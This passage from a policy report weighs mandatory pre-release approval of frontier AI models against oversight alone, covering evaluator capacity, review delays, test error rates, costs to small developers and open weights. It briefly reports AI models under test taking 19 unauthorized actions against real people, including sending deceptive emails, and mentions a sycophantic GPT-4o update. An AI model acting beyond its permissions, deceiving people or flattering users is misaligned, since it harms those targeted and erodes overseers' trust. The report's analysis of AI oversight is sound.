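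The 2026 hacking incidents are strong evidence for compulsory oversight but weaker evidence for requiring approval before release, because most happened during tests or internal work. Government testers also caused some of the problems. Nolan reports that in July, models being tested at the UK institute took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

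That incident also supports the opponents' argument that governments lack the capacity to test every model safely and quickly. CAISI has done about 40 evaluations since August 2024, or about two a month. If it kept that pace while developers submitted three models a month, it would have 12 models waiting after a year, or six months' work. More staff would help, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

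Delaying a release puts a developer at a disadvantage in a market that moves this fast. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that Trump's May draft order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30. A 30-day review would have taken up more than 40% of the time between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and a 90-day review would have outlasted Mythos 5.1's time as Anthropic's newest model. A late release also delays the model's benefits, including any help it would give defenders in finding security flaws.

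Opponents' best scientific argument against requiring models to pass tests before release is that current tests are too inaccurate to decide which models can be released. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and the tests catch eight of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the 190 safe ones. Regulators would then block 27 models, including 19 safe ones, and approve two dangerous ones. Ignoring the delay for models that pass, the rule would be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did at least 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If the tests caught only four dangerous models, the harm would have to be about 4.8 times as great.

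A supporter of required approval who fears a pandemic would accept either figure, because one release that led to a pandemic could do more harm than thousands of delays. An opponent would accept neither if they expect most failures to resemble the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed within days. Weak tests are therefore a strong argument against requiring approval for ordinary products, but a much weaker one where the possible harm is catastrophic and permanent. Official approval could also persuade customers that a model is safe when the testers missed the problem, a risk that the figures don't include.

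Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. If preparing for a review cost $2 million, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million a year and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that even under the voluntary framework, customers might prefer "government-approved" models. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Revenue thresholds like California's would exempt small developers, even those that built dangerous models.

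Both sides also have to decide whom to trust with the tests. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. SAFE avoids that problem by using government staff, but it worsens the shortage of government testers.

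The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest for models with downloadable weights, but a national rule can't cover all of them. If the United States stopped an American company from publishing its weights, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could still publish theirs in China, and Americans could download them the same day.
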